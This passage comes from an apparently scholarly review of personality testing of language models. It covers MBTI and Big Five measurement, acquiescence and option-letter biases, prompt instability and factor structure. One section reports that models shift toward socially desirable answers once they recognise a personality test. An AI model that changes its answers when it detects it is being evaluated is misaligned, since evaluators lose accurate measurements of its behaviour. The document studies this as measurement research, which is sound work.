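The MBTI's strongest advantage is its familiarity. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) uses 16Personalities partly because it is "widely adopted in both academic and public settings". It takes characters' types from an online database, where available, and adds the four letters and their definitions to the model's instructions. A type is a brief way to tell a model how to play a character, and the Big Five has no equally well-known shorthand.

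The MBTI's advantage is more for human readers than for models. When La Cava and Tagarelli asked their models to describe the two frameworks, the descriptions were about equally close in meaning to the experts' versions, with average similarities of 0.67 for the MBTI types and 0.66 for the Big Five traits. A developer can therefore write a prompt in either vocabulary. A type is easier for the public to remember, so a report can add one after the Big Five scores, as long as it names the method that produced the type.

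### What a fair comparison would take

No published study appears to have compared the two frameworks on models with matched items, answer format and scoring. La Cava and Tagarelli used seven answer options for the MBTI-style test and five for the BFI, and their BFI prompt included an extra example about liking to spend time with others. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) assessed characters on both frameworks through interviews, but used a 7-point scale (1 to 7) for one and a 5-point scale (1 to 5) for the other. The nine-model study standardised the instructions, but its Big Five test had more items and used single statements, while the OEJTS uses pairs of opposites.

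A matched study would use the same number of items for each framework, in the same format and with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items balanced, and give them to the same models under the same prompts. Both sets would be scored once as numbers and once as letters. If the Big Five kept its advantage when both sets were scored as numbers, the advantage would come from the traits themselves, and otherwise it would come from the scoring.

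Averaging the answers that La Cava and Tagarelli already collected on the 16Personalities items, instead of converting them to types, would show how much their ENFJ models differed on the four scales.

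## Do a model's answers follow the question or the answer format?

When many language models take the same personality questionnaire, their answers differ mainly because some models tend to choose high numbers on the scale and others low ones, whatever the item says. In June 2026, Meyer and colleagues estimated that this tendency accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models on a Big Five test, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. The tendency is weaker in the most capable models, and a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items cancels most of it. Answers can also change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the earlier questions in a conversation.

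### Separating a trait from a lean

If a model answers 4 out of 5 to "I worry about things", the 4 could reflect something like anxiety, or the model could be giving nearly every item a 4. A reverse-keyed item such as "I keep my cool" can be used to distinguish these cases, because an anxious respondent would give it a low number, while one that favours high numbers would give it another 4.

Meyer and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for each answer:

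answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise.

The midpoint is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The key is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias is the respondent's lean, which adds the same amount to every answer, and the noise is whatever remains. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves

forward mean = trait + bias,

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias.

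The reverse mean here uses the original answers, before the scorer subtracts them from 6. Taking the difference between the two means removes the bias, and taking their sum removes the trait. Therefore

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2,

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint.

A model that averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones has a trait score of 3.4 and a bias of +0.8.

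The same reasoning shows why a whole group of respondents differ. If they differ only in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation ρ between the two means is −1. If they differ only in bias, both means rise together and ρ is +1. For a mixture, let T be the variance of the trait and B the variance of the bias. If trait and bias are independent, each mean has variance T + B, and the covariance of the two means is B − T, so

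ρ = (B − T) / (B + T).

Rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

B / (T + B) = (1 + ρ) / 2.

Any noise left in the means pulls ρ towards zero and the share towards 50%, which would make models and people look more alike than they are.

Reverse-keyed items are easy to mishandle. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit of models as survey respondents, which had subtracted the reverse mean from the forward mean to measure how much a model agrees with everything. By the equations above, that difference measures the trait. The audit had also reversed people's answers to 13 items but not the models', which roughly doubled the apparent gap between models and people on those items.

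### What 56 models did

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 46 open models (1 to 70 billion parameters) and 10 proprietary ones. Each model counted as one respondent and had no assigned persona. It received each item in a fresh context, with the same wording as the human version, and answered at a temperature of zero. The human answers came from an existing dataset of 20,993 people. The table gives the correlation between forward and reverse means.

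| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, in models and (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, in people.

Five of the models answered all 300 items with the same number. Two of these had only about a billion parameters, but one had 30 billion. Without these five models, the correlations still ranged from +0.55 to +0.74, which corresponds to bias shares of about 78% to 87%.

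These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's answer is bias. If every model were equally agreeable, T would be zero and even a tiny lean would account for 100% of the variance. But the leans were often large, so similarity between models is not the whole explanation. Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice, once from forward-keyed items and once from reverse-keyed items, on 14 scales from personality and risk questionnaires and tasks. On their index of this bias, the average person scored 0.09, proprietary models averaged 0.23, and open models averaged 0.48, with the worst model at 0.99.

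Size made little difference among the open models. The correlation between a model's size and the strength of its bias was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and never statistically significant. Proprietary models showed less bias than open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. This comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because noise inflates the bias measured in a single person.

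Four out of five of the models behind the 81–90% figure were open, many of them small, so it shouldn't be applied to the strongest proprietary models. The ten proprietary models were too few for a separate estimate. Their forward and reverse means also tended to correlate positively, but more weakly.

One obvious possible explanation is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a question asserts. Meyer and colleagues found leans both towards and away from agreement, although one might expect models trained to please users to agree too much. Studies of yes–no questions have also found leans in both directions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the effect in people. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), that paper tested 37,975 question variations and found that models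 leaned towards "no" in English. The 2026 benchmark found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no".

The cause of the leans is still unknown. Giving answers that make a good impression is a different problem, covered in the next section. It would raise agreeableness scores and lower neuroticism scores on both kinds of items, so these equations would count it as part of the trait.

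### Why the mix of items matters

After scoring, a forward-keyed answer equals trait plus bias, and a reverse-keyed answer equals trait minus bias. Differences in bias between models therefore make scores on two forward-keyed items rise and fall together, even if the models don't differ in the trait. The same differences move scores on a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item in opposite directions. Bias alone can give an all-forward scale a high Cronbach's alpha, while on a balanced scale it pushes alpha to zero or slightly below.

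Meyer and colleagues tested this on the five IPIP-NEO traits and 24 measures of risk-taking, including choices between gambles. The 29 instruments ranged from entirely forward-keyed to balanced. Across them, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally be considered excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task. In people, the average correlation between items was less strongly related to the share of reverse-keyed items (−0.41), and balanced scales remained consistent.

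Neither the prompt format nor model size explained the pattern. It held in ten conditions that varied whether models saw earlier items, how the researchers read the answers and whether the scale ran forwards or backwards, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. It was also about equally strong in models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. Dropping the IPIP-NEO's negated reverse-keyed items changed the forward–reverse correlations by no more than 0.08, which suggests that the pattern didn't come mainly from models misreading words such as "not", which are common in reverse-keyed items.

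This result doesn't invalidate Serapio-García and colleagues' high alphas. They also used the IPIP-NEO, on which 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed, so a simple lean toward one end of the scale could not have produced GPT-4o's alphas of 0.95 to 0.97. Their personas made the trait variance large, whereas it was small among Meyer and colleagues' models, which had no personas.

The mix of items also affects the score itself:

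score = trait + bias × (1 − 2 × share of reverse-keyed items).

A model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +0.8 would answer 3.8 on average to every item, and scoring would turn the 3.8 on a reverse-keyed item into 2.2. If 2 of 10 items are reverse-keyed, the score is (8 × 3.8 + 2 × 2.2)/10, or 3.48, which makes the model look moderately high on the trait. If 5 of 10 are, the score is 3.0, and the same model looks exactly average.

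The scale with 2 of 10 items reversed is the openness scale of the original BFI. The table applies the formula to the scoring keys in Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* and LCBC's *Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*.

| Scale | Items | Reverse-keyed | Effect of a +0.8 bias on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI extraversion | 8 | 3 | +0.20 |
| BFI agreeableness | 9 | 4 | +0.09 |
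| BFI conscientiousness | 9 | 4 | +0.09 |
| BFI neuroticism | 8 | 3 | +0.20 |
| BFI openness | 10 | 2 | +0.48 |
| Every BFI-2 trait | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Every BFI-2 facet | 4 | 2 | 0 |

None of the original BFI's scales has equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items, though agreeableness and conscientiousness come as close as nine items allow. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, explain that English has many more adjectives for high than for low levels of intellectual and creative interest, which left openness short of reverse-keyed items. The BFI-2 is balanced, but its shortest version, a 15-item form listed in Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, can't be, because it has three items per trait.

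La Cava and Tagarelli's four ENFJ models scored between 3.5 and 4.7 on openness, the least balanced of the BFI's scales. Part of that spread may come from a bias toward agreeing. A model that strongly agreed with all ten openness items would score 4.2, which is what Gemma 7B scored. But Gemma scored low on neuroticism, where the same habit would produce a 3.5, so it must have responded to the content to some extent. Llama-2-7B's 4.7 on openness is higher than any model could get just by agreeing with everything.

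Balancing forward- and reverse-keyed items doesn't fully cancel a bias when it would push answers above 5, the top of the scale. Suppose a model has a trait level of 4.8 and a bias of +0.8. Its forward-keyed answers would average 5.6, but the scale caps them at 5. Its reverse-keyed answers average 2, which scoring turns into 4. The balanced score is then 4.5 instead of 4.8. Even when balance removes the bias, it adds no information about the trait, so if models barely differ in the trait, their balanced scores will mostly reflect noise.

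### Two options instead of five

Meyer and colleagues did not test the MBTI, but two-option items probably have the same problem. Instead of favouring high numbers, a model might favour the letter A or whichever option comes first. On 21 items about extraversion and introversion, a model that always picks A would score 14 to 7 and count as an extravert if A is the extraverted option on 14 of them. If A is the extraverted option on 10, the model would score 10 to 11 and count as an introvert. Because the number of items is odd, the model would be assigned one type or the other even if the extraverted options were split as evenly as possible between A and B.

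Zhang and colleagues found low kappas on the official Form M, never above 0.49, which supports the inference. They swapped the options in two ways, exchanging the descriptions while leaving A and B in place, and exchanging the letters while leaving the descriptions in place. Both checks are useful because a model may favour a letter or a position.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) randomised the letters and positions of survey answers to separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions. It found both preferences on most questions. The preference for the letter A was usually stronger than the preference for the first position, and it persisted in larger models, while the effect of order shrank. The preferred option also varies by model. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models picked the first of four options most often,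 but Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last.

A model's preference for one answer letter can determine its answer even when a question has a correct one. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a school science question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. The small model Phi-3-mini answered A whichever letter the researchers assigned to "heat". When "heat" was under another letter, the model still gave it 32% to 44% of the probability, so the content had some influence, but A got the rest. A personality item has no correct answer to offset the preference for a letter.

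Removing the option letters can reduce a model's bias toward certain options. *GYROval* (2026) reports that doing so on one knowledge test cut a measure of uneven choices from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5. For models that return only text, it recommends repeating the questions with the options in different orders. Telling the model that the order is random does not remove the bias.

### The same question in a different prompt

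Many models also change their answers when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire three times under each of several conditions. The table shows the percentage of items that received the same score all three times when the model saw one item at a time. Picking at random from five options would give 4%.

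| Model | Same prompt | Temperature | Option wording | Option order | Instructions | Item wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 41 | 12 | 12 | 26 | 72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84 | 71 | 69 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 90 | 59 | 37 | 46 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 72 | 25 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 40 | 39 | 8 | 39 | 55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 88 | 49 | 33 | 13 | 47 |
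| Llama-3.1-405B | 93 | 46 | 62 | 54 | 43 | 54 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave identical answers when the prompt stayed the same. When the options appeared in normal, reversed and shuffled order, it gave the same answer all three times for only 10 of the 120 items. Two of its answers to the same item differed by 1.17 points on average, compared with 1.6 for random picks.

Exact agreement is a strict test, since a change from 4 to 5 counts as a failure. Some rewordings might well change a person's answer too, such as one that replaced "Strongly agree" with "Perfectly Compatible". Average trait scores are steadier than single answers. If each answer moved independently by about one point, the average of ten would move by only about 0.3.

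This may help explain why other researchers have been more positive. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a test by Huang and colleagues with 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, option labels and option orders. Sandhan and colleagues acknowledge that Huang's team found personality scores largely robust to such changes. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that most models answered alternative forms of questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality about as consistently as people do, but that the models' answers changed greatly when the options were reversed.

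### Earlier questions and answers

The order of the questions can also affect the answers, unless each item gets a fresh context.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues shuffled the questions 250 times for more than two dozen models. They used the BFI and a questionnaire on three antisocial traits, set the temperature to zero in most experiments, and kept earlier questions and answers in context. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 in their answers to the same question.

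A model that answered 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other would have a standard deviation of 0.3. That variation is noticeable but hardly amounts to a change of personality, and averaging over eight or ten items would usually reduce it further. Tosato and colleagues suggest that such variation could produce dangerous behaviour in rare cases, but their evidence consists of questionnaire answers, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

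Models' answers usually varied more when they reasoned in writing before answering, apparently because different runs produced different justifications. Rewriting the items to suit chatbots, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", didn't make the answers more stable either, so the instability doesn't come only from asking machines about human experiences.

Keeping the conversation history made answers less consistent in models with under 50 billion parameters and more consistent in the four larger models the team tested. Sandhan and colleagues found that with history, agreement across option orders rose in all seven of their models, for example from 45% to 91% in GPT-4 Turbo. They kept the questions in the same order each time, which may have increased agreement, because similar early answers would then influence later ones in similar ways.

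This consistency may come from models copying their earlier answers. To test this, Sandhan and colleagues falsified the history so that the model appeared to have answered every previous item with option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The models normally chose C for two or three of the 120 items. With the false history, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. Grouping the items by trait also shifted the Gemini and Llama profiles, while the GPT profiles stayed much the same.

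The setting of a conversation can also matter. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found stable scores over five trials under neutral conditions, then placed the models in different locations and life events. The scores of ordinary models shifted within limits, but those of AutoGen, a framework that builds agents out of language models, were much less stable. In several locations, AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 on the benchmark's measure of change, compared with about 4 to 6 for another framework, CAMEL.

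### Temperature and time

If a model chose among the five options at random, its expected score would be 3 on every trait. Higher temperatures should therefore pull scores towards the middle, as they did for Llama-3-8B in La Cava and Tagarelli's study.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern when they gave the BFI-2 to six small models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. As temperature rose, neuroticism fell (r = −0.59) and extraversion rose (r = +0.50), while the other three traits showed no clear trend. A pull towards the midpoint of 3 would explain this only if the models started above 3 on neuroticism and below 3 on extraversion. The researchers compare the pattern to creative people, who tend to be less neurotic and more extraverted. They caution that the correlations are exploratory, and they gave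 each item only once at each temperature.

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' answers stay stable over time by giving them the BFI-2 and other questionnaires twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and, for a revised version of the paper, six more models in June 2024. The table shows agreement between the two sittings, measured by weighted kappa, a form of kappa for graded answers.

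| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | .61 | .86 | .73 | .93 | .35 |
| GPT-3.5 | .91 | .79 | .81 | 1.00 | .85 |
| GPT-4 | −.17 | −.20 | −.03 | .49 | −.23 |
| GPT-4o | .86 | .94 | .74 | .93 | .76 |
| Gemini | .35 | .66 | .16 | .76 | .37 |
| Llama 3 | .53 | .97 | .89 | .92 | .85 |
| Mixtral | .72 | .84 | .85 | .92 | .76 |

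GPT-4 agreed with its own earlier answers less than expected by chance on four of the five traits, while GPT-4o's agreement was good on all five. These estimates are imprecise because each trait has only 12 items. For GPT-4's neuroticism, a related coefficient was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.55 to 0.55. The researchers also told the models to pretend to be human, so a model may have played a different person each time it took the test.

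The models reportedly received no updates in the five days between the sittings. A person's mood, memory and circumstances change over that time, but a fixed model given the same prompt in a fresh conversation varies in its answers only by chance. For this reason, *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which repeats questionnaires with simulated respondents, uses the term "generative stability" instead of "test-retest reliability". A comparison across months may measure something different if the company has replaced the model behind the same product name.

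### Stable scores that measure the wrong thing

A model that answers 4 to every item scores 3.6 for openness on the BFI and 3.0 on the BFI-2, because the two tests reverse-score different shares of their openness items. The model gets the same scores every time it takes the tests, even though those scores don't measure openness.

Real models have a milder form of the same problem. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias keeps its direction and approximate size across scales, especially within one questionnaire, so a repeated test would reproduce the bias along with any trait. For the same reason, a profile can identify a model without describing its character. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* could use the pattern of scores and missing answers to identify which model had taken its tests. A steady habit of choosing high numbers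 or skipping certain items would make a model as recognisable as a trait would.

Simulated respondents can be too consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on workplace questionnaires and found that they took one general leaning from a persona and applied it to items that people treat as separate. An employee described positively might therefore score well on everything. On the work performance and engagement questionnaires, the median model's answers also varied only about half as much as people's.

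Scores on Contreras's chatbot questionnaire were stable across repeated runs, correlating at 0.965 or higher on every scale, well above the BFI's retest figures for people. But the questionnaire's scores barely matched people's ratings of the models' behaviour.

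## Do the five traits exist in models, and do they tell models apart?

Researchers have mostly not found the five traits in language models' answers. In the largest study, which Zierahn and colleagues released in July 2026, four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable across 244 models, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. A general tendency to give socially desirable answers could explain much of this. Models differ in repeatable ways, but there is little evidence that they differ on the same five traits as people.

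### What a comparison with people requires

Suppose a chatbot scores 4.3 for agreeableness and a person scores 3.7. A researcher can conclude that the chatbot is more agreeable only if the test items make sense for a chatbot, chatbots' answers group into the same traits as people's answers, and each item relates to its trait in the same way for chatbots and people.

Psychologists call the first requirement content validity, and many Big Five items fail it for models because they describe things a chatbot can't do, such as leaving belongings around or going to parties. Zierahn and colleagues assessed five Big Five inventories and found that the original items did not suit models well enough, but that items adapted for models could. They gave the best of the five to their 244 models. An adapted inventory is a new test, however, so a model's score on it can't be compared with published human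 averages until people have taken the new version too.

The second requirement concerns factor structure, and the third is measurement invariance. A standard way to define invariance starts from a formula for the answer to one item:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise.

An item's loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one point. Its intercept raises or lowers everyone's answer by the same amount. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI systems need their own tests, distinguishes a weaker form of invariance, in which only the loadings match across the two groups, from a strong form, in which the other parameters match too.

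The intercept matters most for comparing averages. For example, the item "Is helpful and unselfish with others" might have a loading of 1 for both people and chatbots, and an intercept of 0 for people. A person with a trait level of 3 would then answer 3. If developers have trained a chatbot to call itself helpful regardless of how it otherwise behaves, its intercept might be 1.2, and it would answer 4.2 at the same trait level. The loading matters for comparing differences, because if it were 0.2 for chatbots, two chatbots one point apart on the trait would give answers only 0.2 apart.

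Comparing models with each other also requires invariance. If "helpful" is a trained phrase in one company's models and a description of behavior in another's, their agreeableness scores aren't comparable.

### Do the answers group into five traits?

Sühr and colleagues ran the best-known test of factor structure, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They began with the 50-item IPIP Big Five Markers, which just over a million people had answered online. After flipping the scores on reverse-keyed items, they subtracted each respondent's average on those items from the average on forward-keyed ones. This difference is twice the bias defined in the previous section, and it should be near zero, as it was for people on average. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models, which often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. GPT-4's figure was high, but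 11% of people had a higher one.

They then had each model answer the BFI-2 as 100 personas, which served as simulated respondents, and looked for five components in the answers. In people, the twelve items for each trait relate strongly to one component and weakly to the others, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items relating to it in opposite directions. None of the three models showed this pattern, whether it saw the items one at a time or together with its earlier answers. GPT-4 came closest, partly separating forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

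Confirmatory factor analysis measured the mismatch. The comparative fit index in the table is 1 when a specified structure accounts perfectly for the correlations among items, and 0.95 is the usual minimum for an acceptable fit. The language models' figures are for items presented one at a time.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | Fit: one factor per trait | Fit: three facets per trait | Fit: all five traits |
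|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | .85 | .47 | .46 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .51 | .39 | .24 |
| GPT-4 | .90 | .74 | .50 | .53 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 |

The human figures don't reach 0.95 either, and with one factor per trait GPT-4 did almost as well as people. (The human figure for all five traits also comes from a different questionnaire, the IPIP Big Five Markers.) The cutoff alone is therefore poor evidence against the models. Dividing each trait into its three facets gives better evidence of a difference, because it brought the human fit close to acceptable and made GPT-4's worse. Adding Soto and John's extra factor for agreeing with everything made the human fit acceptable or nearly so, but the calculation produced no solution for any of the language models.

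Alpha can mislead because it is a sound measure of reliability only if the items of a scale reflect one trait. Llama 2's alpha of .85 would normally count as good, but its fit of .47 suggests that the items don't reflect one trait.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and these models. They did not test whether loadings and intercepts were equal, because that test only makes sense if the same structure fits both groups, and it didn't.

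The evidence has two weaknesses. One hundred respondents are few for a 60-item questionnaire, and fit indices tend to look worse in small samples with many items. The models are also old. Sühr and colleagues presented the work in November 2025, but all three models date from 2023. In Serapio-García and colleagues' persona study, most items did group with the expected trait in GPT-4o, so more capable models may be better at playing a varied set of people.

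Models don't always reproduce the correlations among the five traits found in people. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, had GPT-4 Turbo play Italian university students and compared the correlations among its five trait scores with those of 111 real students. Real students who scored higher on neuroticism tended to score lower on extraversion and openness. When the model played a generic student, most of the correlations were close to zero. When it also received details such as age, subject and housing, the correlations became larger, but some had the wrong sign. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, so the individual correlations are uncertain, but adding personal information clearly did not bring the overall pattern closer to that of the real students.

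In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) used factor analysis on models that were not given personas. They gave 365 people a 60-item questionnaire for HEXACO, the six-trait model, and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models at varying temperatures. People's answers mostly grouped as expected. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis of its answers impossible. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, which suggests that an item's keying affected the answers more than its subject did.

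However, 400 runs of one model differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. If one person took the test 400 times, the answers would vary with mood and carelessness, and we would have no reason to expect that variation to form six traits. Peereboom and colleagues recognise that their method assumes a model is like a population. If a model is more like an individual, the missing structure is weak evidence about whether it has traits.

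Zierahn and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 244 different models from 49 families. They tested whether models that score high on one trait also score high on another, as psychologists do with people. They did not recover the five-factor structure, because four of the traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92.

### How four traits could become one

Suppose that every model's score on a trait is the sum of a tendency to give desirable answers, which affects all traits equally, and something specific to that trait. Let S be the variance of the shared part and U the variance of each specific part. If the parts are independent, the correlation between any two traits is

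r = S / (S + U).

For r to be .92, S must be 11.5 times as large as U, so the shared tendency would account for 92% of the differences between models on each trait.

For example, training might push one model 1.5 points towards the desirable end of every scale and another model only 0.5 points. If both start at 3, the first scores 4.5 for conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness and 1.5 for neuroticism. The second scores 3.5 for the first three and 2.5 for neuroticism. Anyone who knows one of a model's scores can work out the rest, so the other scores add no information.

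Besides desirability, a tendency to choose high numbers would make traits rise together on an inventory with mostly forward-keyed items. Mixing weak and strong models could have the same effect, because weak models that answer almost at random score near 3 on every trait, while stronger ones answer consistently and mostly favourably. Repeating the analysis with only capable assistants and a balanced inventory would help separate these explanations.

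In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found a dominant dimension in a much wider range of tests. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, reduced each questionnaire to one score, and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the next largest for 12.0%. The main component correlated at .91 or more, ignoring sign, with the scores from HEXACO and from a questionnaire designed to detect socially desirable answering.

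To interpret the component, they had three psychology interns rate about 300 items. Items that describe feelings or other inner experiences tended to fall toward one end, and socially desirable items toward the other. The interns' ratings explained only 22.1% of the variation among items along the component.

This suggests another reason models score low on neuroticism. A model will reject "worries a lot" if it denies having feelings or if it picks the most flattering answer. Either way it scores low, whether or not it is calm in any ordinary sense. But the study can't confirm that the five traits merge, because it reduced the BFI-2 to one score before comparing models.

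### The pull towards desirable answers

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the tendency by varying the number of items per prompt. It used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, with a new conversation for each batch of items. With one item per prompt, GPT-4's scores were almost neutral, at 3.25 for conscientiousness, 3.64 for agreeableness and 2.87 for neuroticism. With 20 items, they were 4.20, 4.41 and 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 1.2 human standard deviations.

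Other models' scores shifted in the same direction. As the number of items rose from one to ten, Llama 3's scores shifted by 0.98 human standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62, GPT-3.5's by 0.48 and Llama 2's by 0.18. Larger and newer models tended to shift more.

Salecha and colleagues think the models change their answers when the prompt reveals a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test shifted its answers even when it saw only one item, by about as much as showing it five items. This supports their explanation. When a model sees many items, its earlier answers could also exaggerate any initial lean, but that can't account for a shift on a single item. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize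 LLM Behavior* (2025) similarly argues that the items contain cues clear enough for a model to recognise the trait and give the approved answer.

A habit of agreeing can't explain the whole effect. GPT-4's scores shifted by 0.76 points when every item was worded positively and by 0.37 when every item was reversed. An increase in agreement would add to one figure and subtract from the other, so their average, about 0.57, roughly estimates the shift towards desirable answers alone.

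Models' desirable scores most likely come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions scored closer to the desirable end. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism in tuned models. It reports a difference in openness of about 1.5 standard deviations. That figure seems to come from a logistic regression, whose coefficients measure how well a score predicts whether a model is tuned, not how far apart the two groups are, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

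Comparing a model before and after training is a good way to study the training, because the two versions share most of their history, but the results are harder to interpret for questionnaires. Base models often answer almost at random, which puts their scores near 3, so any training that made the answers more coherent would move the scores away from 3. Most people describe themselves favourably, and a model could have learned this from ordinary text before anyone trained it to be helpful. Training one base model in several ways, with and without rewards for being agreeable, would show how much the rewards contribute to the scores.

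### How much do models differ?

If assistants all go through similar training, their profiles should look alike, and they often do. The early paper *AI Psychometrics* called the Big Five profiles of six English-language models "surprisingly homogeneous". *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave each of three OpenAI models the BFI 20 times. The table shows the models' average scores alongside human averages and standard deviations.

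| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

The three models' agreeableness scores are within 0.03 points of one another. Their conscientiousness and extraversion scores differ by more than 0.6 points, a gap that would be noticeable between two people.

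Other researchers emphasise the differences between models. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui, 2026) reports that Heston and Gillette tested four chatbots and found distinct profiles that recurred over repeated trials. Gemini averaged 68.7 for agreeableness, while ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus averaged about 94.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found significant differences among their six small models on every BFI-2 trait except neuroticism. Judging by their test statistics, the choice of model accounts for roughly 30% to 50% of the variation in ranks on the other four traits. A general tendency to choose high ratings can't explain these differences, because half of the items for each trait are reverse-scored.

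These percentages and Zierahn and colleagues' 3% are shares of different totals, so they don't necessarily conflict. In the six-model study, the only other source of variation was a repeat of the same test at another temperature, so a model that barely changes its answers will stand out even if it differs only slightly from the rest. A significant result shows that the difference is not zero, but the difference may still be small by human standards.

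How damaging the 3% is depends on what makes up the other 97%. If the rest is mostly chance variation in single answers, averaging would remove much of it. By the standard formula for averages, 60 such answers per model would give scores with a reliability of about .65, enough for a rough ranking. If the 3% already refers to averaged trait scores, those scores can barely rank the models. Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the differences between the models they tested to response bias, so even a stable ranking might reflect that bias rather than traits.

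There is also little evidence that models from the same company share a character. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou sorted their six models into clusters and suggested that the models' designs help explain the clusters. They say the analysis isn't causal, though. Their type of clustering method arranges any set of profiles into a tree, and the models also differed in training data. On the main component that Plisiecki and colleagues found, the 50 models scored from about −10 to 8. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.5. These gaps, about 12 and 13 points, are each around two-thirds of the full range.

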